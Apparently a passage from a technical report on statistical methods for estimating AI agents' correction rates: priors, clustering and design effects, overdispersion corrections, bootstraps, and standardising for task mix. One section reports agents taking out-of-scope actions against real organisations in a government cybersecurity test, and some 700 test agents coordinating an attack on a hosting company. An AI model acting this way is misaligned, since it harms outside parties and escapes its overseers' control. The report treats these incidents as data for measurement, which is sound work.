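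After 50 tasks without a correction, the bound depends mostly on the prior, and the highest of the four bounds is more than three times the lowest. When there are no corrections, the flat prior gives exactly the rule of three. After 60 corrections, the four bounds are close together.

Even priors meant to express no knowledge can give different upper bounds. Winkler and colleagues tried several standard ones on the 167 patients without a reaction and found upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%. They then built an informative prior centred on the old product's risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new product's risk was below 0.75%. It was equivalent to data from only 28 imaginary patients, but it lowered the upper bound to 0.11%, a sixteenth of the figure from the rule of three. This prior has more influence than the number of imaginary patients suggests because it puts most of its probability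 very close to zero.

Winkler and colleagues defend informative priors by arguing that the alternatives also contain assumptions, often absurd ones. A flat prior on the proportion of patients who will have a serious reaction gives a 50% chance that it is more than half, which no doctor would believe. They argue that analysts should be candid about everything they know and report the whole posterior instead of a deliberately pessimistic bound.

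One paper's main example is Casey, a newborn who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate. Using that bound as the rate gives a 1.8% chance that Casey had the disorder. Using the posterior mean of 1 in 14,000, from a prior based on expert advice, gives 5.3%. The seemingly cautious bound therefore made the disorder look less likely. Likewise, a team that uses an upper bound for an agent monitor's false-alarm rate will underestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

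Bowyer and colleagues also use Bayesian intervals but prefer flat priors, so that the error bars depend on the test results and not on beliefs about the model. They say an informative prior can give tighter intervals but helps only if it is right, and that the choice of prior can be arbitrary. Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would be right in repeated use, avoid priors altogether. Their strongest reason is that an exact upper bound keeps its 95% guarantee whatever the true rate is, so a customer can accept it without sharing the developer's optimism about the model.

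The frequentist bound or a flat prior is the safer basis for a decision to reduce supervision, because a prior taken from the old version assumes that the new one behaves similarly, which is what the test is meant to check. An informative prior is more useful for planning, where an error in either direction costs money. The posterior also gives a distribution for future counts. After Agent A's 60 corrections, the Jeffreys prior implies a 95% range of about 40 to 83 corrections in the next 1,000 tasks. This range is wider than the interval of 46 to 77 for the expected count because it includes chance variation in the new tasks as well as uncertainty about the rate.

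If a team uses an informative prior, it should publish $a$ and $b$ with the result so that anyone who disagrees with them can substitute other values and recalculate the bound. If a reasonable change in the prior would reverse the decision, the log is too short to support the decision.

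## When corrections come in clusters

The intervals calculated so far treat Agent A's 1,000 tasks as independent, but the tasks came from 20 people, who each gave it 50. The table shows one way the invented log's 60 corrections could be divided among those people, next to what a Poisson model with one common rate would predict.

| Corrections per user | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
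| Users in the invented log | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Users expected with one common rate | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The four users in the last column had 6, 7, 9 and 11 corrections, more than half of the total. If all users had the same correction rate, the variance of their counts would be about equal to the mean of 3, but it is 9.8. Statisticians call this excess variation *overdispersion*. The estimate is still 6%, but it is much less certain than an estimate from 60 independent corrections.

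### Why corrections cluster

Tasks can share a user, a session, a codebase, a prompt, a model version or an outage. One user may step in at the first odd-looking edit while another waits for the test results. An early misunderstanding stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. A codebase without documentation causes trouble in every task that touches it, and an ambiguous line in a team's standing prompt affects everyone who uses the prompt. All tasks that run on one model version share its weaknesses, and an outage can stop all of a company's agents at once.

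Corrections can cluster because groups have different rates. One user's work may need a correction in 20% of tasks and a colleague's in 2%, even if no correction makes the next more likely. Corrections can also cluster because one event triggers several, as when a faulty configuration file causes ten in a row. The team should then repair the file, and the rate should fall back. If the users' rates differ, the team may need to supervise some people's work more closely for as long as that work continues.

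The times of the corrections help to tell these apart. A user with a high but steady rate has corrections scattered across the whole log, while a faulty file produces a burst. Pan and colleagues describe a model of such triggering, which another team fitted to simulated errors in the perception software of self-driving cars. The error rate of module $m$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_m(t) = \lambda_m^{0}(t) + \sum_{n \neq m}\lambda_{m,n}^{p}(t)$$

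where $\lambda_m^{0}$ is the module's own baseline and $\lambda_{m,n}^{p}$ is what earlier errors in module $n$ add to it. Models that treated the modules as independent fitted worse.

### The design effect

Suppose each user contributes $m$ tasks, and let $\rho$ be the *intraclass correlation*, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same user. If each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a user's total is

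$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. With 50 tasks per user and $\rho = 0.05$, it is $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$. Agent A's 1,000 tasks therefore give as precise an estimate of its rate as roughly 290 independent tasks would. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 3.45, or 1.86, so the 95% interval around 6% widens from 4.5–7.5% to 3.3–8.7%.

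At a rate of 6%, even a correlation of 0.05 means that the users' true rates have a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points.

More tasks from the same people add little information. The table keeps $\rho$ at 0.05.

| Users | Tasks per user | Total tasks | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
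| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 25.95 | 385 |

However long the team watches the same 20 users, it cannot estimate the rate among users in general more precisely than it could from 400 independent tasks ($20/0.05$), so a better estimate requires more users.

Heavy users make the problem worse. When groups differ in size, the analyst replaces $m$ with $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$, which gives large groups more weight. If one of the 20 users had 525 tasks and the others 25 each, the average would still be 50 tasks, but the design effect would be 15.3 and the log would carry only as much information as 65 independent tasks. Clustering is much less of a concern in Anthropic's expertise study, which has about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but Anthropic still clustered the standard errors of its main regression by user.

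The correlation depends heavily on what the tasks share. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it in two AI benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, and for a typical AI system, differences between repositories accounted for 3.4% of the variance in success. In GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school maths question by changing its details, differences between question templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variance.

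Repeated attempts at the same task are also closely related. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two AI models 64 times on each question from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the question's difficulty. The paper's formula for the standard error divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. Even at a correlation of 0.304, 64 runs per question have a design effect of about 20, so the formula would make the standard error 4.5 times too small for a conclusion about GAIA-like tasks in general.

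### Estimating the correlation

An analyst can estimate $\rho$ by checking whether users' rates differ by more than chance would explain:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{B - W}{B + (m-1)W}$$

$B$ is $m$ times the variance of the users' observed rates, and $W$ is the average variance of outcomes within one user's tasks. Subtracting $W$ removes the differences that would appear by chance even if every user had the same true rate. In the invented log, $B$ is 0.196 and $W$ is 0.054, which gives $\hat\rho = 0.05$.

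Twenty users are too few to estimate $\rho$ precisely. The standard 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.12, so the design effect could be from 2.1 to 6.8. The interval assumes normally distributed outcomes, but rare corrections aren't normally distributed, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Leaving out the user with 11 corrections would lower $\hat\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.034. With only a few users, the estimate can even be negative. Analysts usually set a negative estimate to zero, but that doesn't mean the tasks are independent.

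Even a tiny correlation matters when each group has hundreds of members. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined a test with 12,032 questions in only 14 subjects. At about 860 questions per subject, a correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 9.6. The study compared neighbouring models in a top-ten ranking and resampled the subjects to get an interval for $\rho$ for each pair. The interval was well above zero for three of the nine pairs.

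A team with few groups can take $\rho$ from earlier work instead. Qiu used the public results of ten AI systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much scores would vary for 119 others. For a typical system, concentrating a 40-task test on two repositories raised the standard deviation of the score by 25%, close to the predicted 27%. The score was therefore about as precise as one from 26 random tasks. Results from three systems predicted almost as well as results from ten.

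The correlation for individual systems ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, so a borrowed value is best used for planning, until the team has enough results to estimate its own. The transfer worked between systems that had attempted the same 500 tasks, so a correlation from another company's users may not transfer as well.

### Widening the standard errors

Several methods widen the interval to allow for clustering, and on Agent A's log they give about the same answer. They differ in when they fail. The simplest uses the *Pearson dispersion*, which compares the actual scatter of the counts with the scatter that a Poisson model predicts. For $g$ groups with counts $k_i$ and predicted counts $\hat\mu_i$, it is

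$$\phi = \frac{1}{g-1}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{(k_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{\hat\mu_i}$$

A value near 1 is consistent with a common Poisson rate. Agent A's value is 3.26, and with 20 users and one common rate, $\phi$ would exceed 1.6 in only about 5% of logs. A *quasi-Poisson* analysis keeps the estimated rate and multiplies its standard error by $\sqrt\phi$, here 1.81. The interval is again 3.3–8.7%. (When the model also estimates a trend, the analyst divides by $g-2$ instead of $g-1$.)

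Pan and colleagues applied this correction to 479 disengagements, in which a self-driving car under test left autonomous mode. Four companies reported them in California between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, they estimated how disengagements per mile changed from month to month. The intervals below follow from the published slopes and corrected errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Dispersion | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval after correction |
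|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo's slope was 1.9 standard errors below zero before the correction, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and only 1.3 after it, too few to distinguish the trend from no change. Pony AI had the largest dispersion, but its decline was steep enough to remain clear. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring and not yet report progress.

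The correction adjusts the variance but doesn't identify its cause. Pan and colleagues mention changes in the fleet or the routes as possible causes, and their monthly totals don't show differences between vehicles. If several bad months in a row shared a cause, the months would not be independent, and the corrected standard errors could still be too small.

An analyst also has to count corrections by the groups in which they cluster, such as users. If $\phi$ were calculated from Agent A's individual tasks, each with one correction or none, it would be 0.94 no matter how unevenly the corrections were spread among users. A software package would then report no overdispersion, even though the log has a great deal of it.

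*Cluster-robust standard errors* avoid having to estimate $\phi$ or $\rho$. For each user, the analyst subtracts the expected number of corrections from the actual number. The standard error of the rate is then

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(y_{ic}-\bar y)\Big)^2}$$

where $y_{ic}$ is 1 if task $i$ of user $c$ needed a correction and 0 otherwise, $\bar y$ is the overall rate and $n$ is the number of tasks. A user with 11 corrections instead of 3 adds $8^2 = 64$ to the outer sum. The sum for all 20 users is 186, so the standard error is 1.36 percentage points, compared with 0.75 if the tasks were independent.

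Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this method from the social sciences to language-model tests, where several questions may concern the same passage of text. On three tests, clustered standard errors were 3.05, 1.88 and 1.10 times the ordinary ones. The highest ratio corresponds to a design effect of 9.3. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for this kind of analysis, on the grounds that no standard, tested tool existed for the available statistics.

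The formula needs many groups because it estimates the variation between groups from those in the log, and on average it underestimates that variation when there are few. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions in related groups and found that, with little data, even the clustered normal intervals contained the true rate too rarely.

### Resampling whole users

The *cluster bootstrap* estimates the uncertainty by simulation. The analyst draws 20 users at random from the log with replacement, including all 50 tasks each time a user is drawn. Some users appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst calculates the rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For Agent A, the standard deviation of the resampled rates would be about 1.36 percentage points, the same as the cluster-robust standard error.

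Resampling single tasks would give too narrow an interval because it would break up the clusters. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) compared resampling single conversations between pairs of AI models with resampling whole pairings and then conversations within each. The second method gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide. However, one of the paper's comparisons had only five pairings, which may be too few for even the wider interval to be reliable.

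Qiu tested how often the cluster bootstrap's 95% interval contained the true score when a 40-task SWE-bench test drew on only a few repositories.

| Repositories | Tasks from each | Cluster bootstrap | Ordinary interval widened with a borrowed $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 53% | 94–95% |
| 1 | 40 | 0% | 94–95% |

With one repository, every resample is identical and the interval has no width. The bootstrap's coverage rose to 82% with four repositories and 91% with eight, still below 95%. The widened interval did well because it estimated the variation between repositories from other systems' results. But when a model had 16 attempts at each maths problem and needed only one success, the widened interval covered the true score as little as 76% of the time.

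The bootstrap also fails when there are no corrections, because every resample then gives a rate of zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tests a version that adds an imaginary person with one outcome of each kind, so some resamples include outcomes that the real data lack. The same study describes a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which resamples people and then each person's texts. Its intervals are wider, which may suit a cautious team.

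### Modelling the differences between users

The methods above widen the interval around one average rate. A manager may also want to know how much users differ, which requires a model of their rates. The *negative binomial* model gives each user a Poisson count but lets the underlying rate vary between users according to a gamma distribution. A count with mean $\mu$ then has variance

$$\mu + \alpha\mu^2$$

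The first term is ordinary Poisson variation and the second comes from differences between users. Matching this formula to the invented log's mean of 3 and variance of 9.8 gives $\alpha = 0.75$. The model predicts 4.2 users with no corrections and 3.4 with six or more. The log has four users in each group, so the fit is much better than the Poisson model's.

The negative binomial and quasi-Poisson models weight heavy users differently. For a user with 500 tasks and an expected count of 30, the quasi-Poisson variance would be 98 and the negative binomial variance about 700. In estimating the overall rate, the quasi-Poisson model would therefore give this user ten times the weight of a user with 50 tasks, and the negative binomial model only 1.4 times. If heavy users need less help per task, the two models will give different rates. The quasi-Poisson rate describes the average task, while the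 negative binomial rate is closer to that of the average user.

A good negative binomial fit doesn't show why corrections cluster. The distribution can arise from lasting differences between users, but also when every user has the same rate of separate faults and each fault produces a burst of corrections of random size. Only the times or causes of the corrections could distinguish these explanations.

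Differences between tasks can also look like differences between groups. In Qiu's SWE-bench data, allowing for task difficulty cut the typical correlation within repositories from 0.034 to 0.012. Qiu also grouped 500 maths problems by subject and difficulty, and the design effect predicted the extra variation fairly well. But the extra variation disappeared when every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. A team that finds large differences between users should check whether they bring different kinds of tasks before concluding that some direct the agent better.

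A *random-effects* model gives each user a separate rate and estimates how those rates are distributed. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian version with

$$\theta_u \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big) \qquad\qquad K_u \sim \text{Binomial}(m_u,\,\theta_u)$$

Here $\theta$ is the overall rate, $\theta_u$ is user $u$'s rate, $K_u$ is the number of that user's $m_u$ tasks that need a correction, and $d$ determines how similar the users are. In this model, $\rho = 1/(d+1)$, so a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to $d = 19$.

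The model also improves the estimates for individual users by pulling extreme results towards the average. With $d = 19$ and an overall rate of 6%, a user with no corrections in 50 tasks gets an estimate of 1.7% instead of 0%, and a user with 11 corrections gets 17.6% instead of 22%.

In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, this was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured it because the simulated data came from the same model and prior distributions as the analysis. Those priors may also be a poor choice for agent logs. The prior for $d$ has a mean of 1, which implies strongly correlated tasks, and it gives values of 19 or more a probability of only about 6 in a billion. A team that expects a small correlation should choose a much wider prior and check how much the result depends on it.

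All of these methods assume that the groups are independent. If an outage affected all 20 users on the same afternoon, grouping by user would wrongly treat their corrections as independent. The analyst could group by day instead, or count the outage as a single event and report it separately. Every task in Agent A's log ran on one model version, so no analysis of that log can show how much the rate would vary between versions.

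### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Clusters also appear in tests of AI agents' behaviour. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In 10 of them, an agent took actions against real people or organisations that were outside the scope of the test. AISI identified 19 such actions, which were not interventions but raise the same counting problem.

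Nineteen actions in 122 runs make an average of 0.156 per run. With a common Poisson rate, the expected number of runs with at least one action is

$$122 \times (1 - e^{-0.156}) \approx 18$$

The actual number was 10, so the actions were concentrated in fewer runs than chance would predict.

Differences between models explain little of this. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. The remaining 44 runs, with other models, had none. Separate Poisson rates for each model still predict about 16 affected runs. If Mythos 5's 17 actions were spread at random across its 43 runs, the chance that they would all fall in nine or fewer runs would be about 1 in 3,000.

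AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The share of affected runs, 10 of 122 or 8%, is therefore a better starting point than the number of actions. The 95% Wilson interval for that share is 4.5–14.4%, which is probably too narrow because it is calculated as if the runs were independent. Some later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, and several runs had the same kind of error in their instructions.

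### One event or 700?

The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

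The share was 700 of 1,200 agents, or 58%. If each agent had decided independently, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But the agents shared an environment and influenced one another, and many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. METR found that 9 agents in a random sample of 30 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. All 1,200 agents belong to one cluster, so we can't tell from these data how much the share would vary from one such test to another.

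The 58% also applies only to agents that had made contact. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If it launched 20,000, then 700 would be 3.5% of them. That figure would not be a general rate of misconduct either, because most of those agents never encountered the group.

Whether to count one event or 700 depends on the decision. An organisation that wants to know how many agents it may have to stop at once should plan for hundreds. To estimate how often a test leads to an attack of this kind, the organisation would count the incident as one event and use the number of separate tests as the exposure. If one of 20 separate tests had led to such an attack, the rate would be 5% per test, with an exact 95% interval from 0.1% to 25%, whether 7 agents or 700 had taken part.

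## Comparing agents that do different work

An agent's *task mix*, the shares of different kinds and difficulties of work it receives, changes its estimated correction rate, whereas clustering only makes the estimate less certain. Differences in task mix can therefore put two agents in the wrong order. In the invented logs below, Agent C works for the same company as Agent A. A's 60 corrections are now split into 16 on short tasks and 44 on long ones, instead of the earlier 36 and 24.

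| Invented logs | Agent A | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 16 corrections in 800 (2%) | 6 corrections in 400 (1.5%) |
| Long tasks | 44 corrections in 200 (22%) | 90 corrections in 600 (15%) |
| All tasks | 60 corrections in 1,000 (6%) | 96 corrections in 1,000 (9.6%) |

C needs less help than A on both short and long tasks but more help overall, because long tasks need about ten times as many corrections as short ones and make up 60% of C's work but only 20% of A's. Statisticians call this a *Simpson's reversal*, or Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group changes sign when the groups are combined. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces a closely related warning to the statistician Udny Yule in 1903, almost half a century before Simpson's paper.

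A manager who saw only the bottom row would supervise the better agent more closely. If the tasks are independent, the overall difference of 3.6 percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 5.9. Ten times as many tasks in the same mix would narrow the interval, but the difference would still be misleading.

### A reversal in real pull requests

*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in 71,677 pull requests from six coding agents. Some of the pull requests contain a "Co-Authored-By" line, which credits a second author. The line is a rough sign of human involvement at best, because agents can add it themselves. Developers merged 55.6% of the pull requests with the line and 77.5% of those without it, so having a human co-author appeared to make a merge less likely.

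The gap came mostly from OpenAI's Codex, which produced half of the pull requests, had 82.9% of them merged, and used the line in only 1.2%. Overall, pull requests with the line were merged 21.8 percentage points less often than those without it, but when Codex is excluded they were merged 23.7 points more often.

Even within a single agent, the difference shrank when similar pull requests were compared. For GitHub's Copilot, pull requests with the line did 41.9 points better. Comparing only pull requests in the same repository reduced this to 35.4 points, and allowing for the number of commits (saved sets of changes) reduced it to 24.1. Among pull requests with more than one commit, the difference was −1.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. For Devin, a coding agent from Cognition AI, the gap shrank from 26.8 points to 2.8 within repositories.

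The last step for Copilot may rest on few cases. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier analysis of 33,596 pull requests, included only 38 from Copilot with several commits and no co-author line. That was enough to reliably detect only effects of about 22 points or more.

### Direct standardisation

*Direct standardisation* asks what each agent's rate would be if both had the same task mix. The analyst chooses the shares $s_i$ of each kind of task and applies them to the agent's own rates $r_i$:

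$$\text{standardised rate} = \sum_i s_i\, r_i$$

On an even mix of short and long tasks, A's rate is $0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 22\% = 12\%$ and C's is $0.5 \times 1.5\% + 0.5 \times 15\% = 8.25\%$.

| Task mix (invented) | Agent A | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| 80% short, 20% long (A's own) | 6% | 4.2% |
| 50% short, 50% long | 12% | 8.25% |
| 40% short, 60% long (C's own) | 14% | 9.6% |

C does better on every mix because it is better at both kinds of task. The rates more than double from the top row to the bottom, so a standardised rate is meaningless unless the team publishes the mix with it. Standardising also reduces precision. On the even mix, the difference is 3.75 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.0. The interval is wide mainly because half the weight in A's rate now falls on its 200 long tasks.

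When neither agent is better at everything, the choice of mix can decide which has the higher standardised rate. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 pull requests from five agents. Developers accepted 77.9% of Codex's and 61.6% of Devin's. Codex had a much higher acceptance rate for bug fixes (83.0% against 45.6%), but Devin had a slightly higher one for tests (64.7% against 59.6%). For a team that delegates only these two kinds of work, Codex would have the higher standardised rate unless tests made up more than 88% of the mix. The sensible mix is therefore the work the team plans to delegate, and the team should choose it before anyone calculates the rates.

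An analyst can also split the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the agents' rates and a part due to their mixes. Keiding and Clayton give a formula that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. If $a_i$ and $c_i$ are the two agents' task shares, and $r_i^A$ and $r_i^C$ their rates, then

$$R_C - R_A = \sum_i (r_i^C - r_i^A)\,\frac{a_i+c_i}{2} \;+\; \sum_i (c_i - a_i)\,\frac{r_i^A+r_i^C}{2}$$

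For A and C, the sums are −3.1 points from C's better performance and +6.7 points from its harder work, so C's observed overall rate is 3.6 points higher than A's. The same calculation works for one agent in two different months.

### Indirect standardisation

*Indirect standardisation* keeps each agent's own task mix and borrows the rates from somewhere else. At A's rates, C's tasks would have needed $400 \times 2\% + 600 \times 22\% = 140$ corrections. C needed 96, so the ratio of observed to expected corrections is

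$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{96}{140} = 0.69$$

The actuary F. G. P. Neison proposed both kinds of standardisation to the Statistical Society of London in January 1844. He later used the indirect kind to study heavy drinkers. The general population's death rates predicted 110 deaths among them, but 357 had died, a ratio of 3.25.

For the agent under study, the method requires only the total number of corrections and the number of tasks of each kind. A team can therefore calculate 96/140 for C even if it never recorded which tasks needed corrections. The method also suits a new agent that has done only a handful of tasks of each kind.

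Yule's approximate standard error for the ratio is $\sqrt{O}/E$, here 0.07, which gives an interval of 0.55 to 0.82. The formula treats the expected number as known, which works for national death rates, but A's rates come from only 60 corrections. Including their uncertainty widens the interval to about 0.50 to 0.94.

With several agents, these ratios can produce an unfair ranking. Suppose a team uses A's rates as the benchmark for two more invented agents.

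| Invented logs | Agent D | Agent E |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 900 at 4% | 100 at 5% |
| Long tasks | 100 at 22% | 900 at 23% |
| Observed corrections | 58 | 212 |
| Expected at A's rates | 40 | 200 |
| Ratio | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| Rate on an even mix | 13% | 14% |

D needs less help than E on both kinds of task but has the worse ratio. An agent's ratio averages its rate relative to A's on each kind of task, weighted by the corrections the team would expect there. D's rate on short tasks is twice A's, and those tasks account for 45% of its expected corrections. E's rate on short tasks is two and a half times A's, but those tasks account for only 1% of its expected corrections, so they hardly affect its ratio.

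If an agent's rates were the same multiple of A's on every kind of task, its ratio would equal that multiple whatever its mix of tasks. C nearly meets this condition, since its rate is 0.75 times A's on short tasks and 0.68 times A's on long ones. Comparing C with A would be fair even if C didn't meet it, because the ratio of 0.69 compares both agents on C's mix. Comparing C's ratio with D's can mislead, because each ratio uses a different mix.

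### What hospitals learned about these ratios

Hospitals have had the same problem for much longer. US hospitals used to report crude rates, such as infections per operation. The Texas health department's *Understanding the HAI Data* explains that these rates ignored differences between health care settings, which made fair comparison difficult. Health agencies now use a *standardized infection ratio*, which compares a facility's infections with the number that a regression model predicts at 2022 national rates, according to CDC's *SIR Model Explorer*.

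Two of CDC's rules would also suit agents. The *NHSN Guide to the SIR* (2019) gives no ratio when the model predicts fewer than one infection, because a single case could then double or triple the result. *Talking Points Hospital Leadership* (2024) advises against comparing ratios that use different baseline years. If a team updates its benchmark from A's January rates to A's June rates, it should also recalculate the old ratios.

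The ratios remain open to the same objection as those of D and E. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, set out five requirements for a fair measure of hospital deaths and proved that the usual ratio meets only two of them. In one of their invented examples, two hospitals have the same mortality in one group of patients and the second hospital has lower mortality in the other, yet the second hospital gets the worse ratio if the benchmark for the first group exceeds 14%. They also cite Yule's 1934 warning that indirect standardisation is safe only for comparing single pairs of populations.

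Roessler and colleagues also found that when the benchmark is the average of the hospitals being compared, a large hospital pulls it towards its own results. In another of their examples, a hospital with high mortality triples in size and moves ahead of one that had a better ratio, although no hospital's care has changed. Similarly, Codex would account for about half of a benchmark averaged over the pull requests that Yu, Liu and Zhang studied.

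Direct standardisation avoids these problems but needs a usable rate for every agent on every kind of task. It is the better way to rank several agents when the logs are large enough to provide those rates.

### Regression models

With two lengths of task, an analyst can standardise by hand. With a dozen types of task, several programming languages and many codebases, most combinations would have too few tasks for a separate rate. A regression can adjust for all of these at once by assuming a simple relationship between them. For corrections, the usual starting point is a Poisson regression:

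$$\log E[K_i] = \log x_i + \alpha + \gamma\, c_i + \delta\, l_i$$

Here $K_i$ is the number of corrections in row $i$ of the data, $x_i$ is the row's exposure, $c_i$ is 1 for Agent C and 0 for Agent A, and $l_i$ is 1 for long tasks and 0 for short ones. The offset $\log x_i$ keeps expected corrections proportional to exposure. The offset is zero if each row is a single task, since $x_i = 1$, while a row that summarises C's 400 short tasks has $x_i = 400$. Measuring exposure in agent-hours instead would make the comparison depend on the agents' speeds again.

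The quantity $e^{\gamma}$ is C's correction rate relative to A's. Leaving out task length gives 1.6, the misleading overall ratio of 9.6% to 6%. Including it gives 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.97. With task length included, long tasks are also estimated to need 10.7 times as many corrections as short ones.

This model assumes that C's advantage over A is proportionally the same on all tasks. Adding a term $c_i l_i$ would let the advantage vary with task length, but C had only six corrections on short tasks, so the ratio for those tasks could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9. The log may not contain enough data to support a more complex model. Still, the results for Devin and Codex show that a single ratio can hide a large weakness on a particular kind of work.

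A manager may prefer a predicted rate to a ratio. The analyst can use the fitted model to predict how many corrections each agent would need on the tasks planned for next month, then divide by the number of tasks. This is direct standardisation again, but with smoother estimates where the log has few records.

*Mixed-effects* models extend the regression to groups such as codebases by adding a term $u_j$ for each codebase $j$. They assume that these terms follow a normal distribution with mean zero, which pulls estimates based on few tasks towards the average, as in the random-effects model for users. The standard model also assumes that $u_j$ is unrelated to the choice of agent. If the company gives C its worst-documented codebases, that assumption fails and C will look worse than it is. The analyst can instead estimate a separate constant for each codebase, as both studies of co-authorship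 did for each combination of agent and repository. The comparison between two agents then uses only codebases where both worked.

*Item-response* models go further and give each task its own difficulty. They come from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. If agent $j$ has ability $\theta_j$ and task $i$ has difficulty $b_i$, the probability $p_{ij}$ that the task needs a correction follows

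$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b_i - \theta_j$$

METR's time-horizon curve is a model of this kind for failure. It uses the logarithm of human working time as a proxy for difficulty and has an additional parameter for the slope.

An analyst can't estimate the full model from ordinary work logs, because usually only one agent does each task. Adding 1 to C's ability and to the difficulty of every task it did would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the analyst can't tell whether C is a better agent or had easier tasks. The agents need to share some tasks, or the analyst needs an outside measure of difficulty.

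### Measures of difficulty

Human working time doesn't depend on the agent, but it is expensive to collect, and METR's tests showed that it captures only part of a task's difficulty for AI models.

The type of task is much easier to record. Pinna and colleagues found acceptance rates ranging from 84.0% for routine chores to 55.4% for performance improvements, with documentation at 82.1% and new features at 66.1%. They call task type a dominant factor. However, the gap between Codex and Devin on bug fixes was 37 percentage points, larger than the gap between any two of those types. Task type may also predict difficulty in one setting but not in another. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that acceptance differed clearly between categories of work on Android projects but hardly at all on iOS projects.

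A language model can rate each task from its transcript. In a February 2026 note on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, METR had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. These estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of human estimates, and the two correlated at 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. The comparison used only 34 human estimates, 26 of them from people judging their own transcripts. In most cases, GPT-5's estimate was higher than the human one.

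METR designed these estimates to measure how much time AI saves, so the estimates would need changes before they could be used to compare correction rates. The model counted only successful work, so a task that the user rejected counted as zero minutes. An agent that failed at a day's work would therefore appear to have had an easy task. For a fair comparison, the model should estimate the time from the request and the state of the files before the agent starts, without access to the transcript.

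Even unbiased errors in a difficulty rating can make the adjustment fail. Suppose a model labels A's and C's tasks as short or long and mislabels a random 20% of each kind.

| Corrections by the model's label (invented) | Agent A | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled short | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Labelled long | 12.0% | 13.1% |
| Even mix | 7.6% | 9.1% |

C now looks worse on both kinds of task. A larger share of its "short" tasks are really long ones, because it did more long tasks. With 10% of the labels wrong, C would be barely ahead on an even mix, at 8.7% to A's 9.2%. Ratings that are off by a factor of two to three could easily mislabel this many tasks. If short tasks took a person 15 minutes and long ones 90, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would be 37 minutes, so an error of about 2.4 times would be enough to mislabel a task. A team that relies on a model's ratings should therefore have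 people rate a random sample of the tasks too, and check how much the result changes when it corrects for the errors they find.

### How the mix changed in Claude Code

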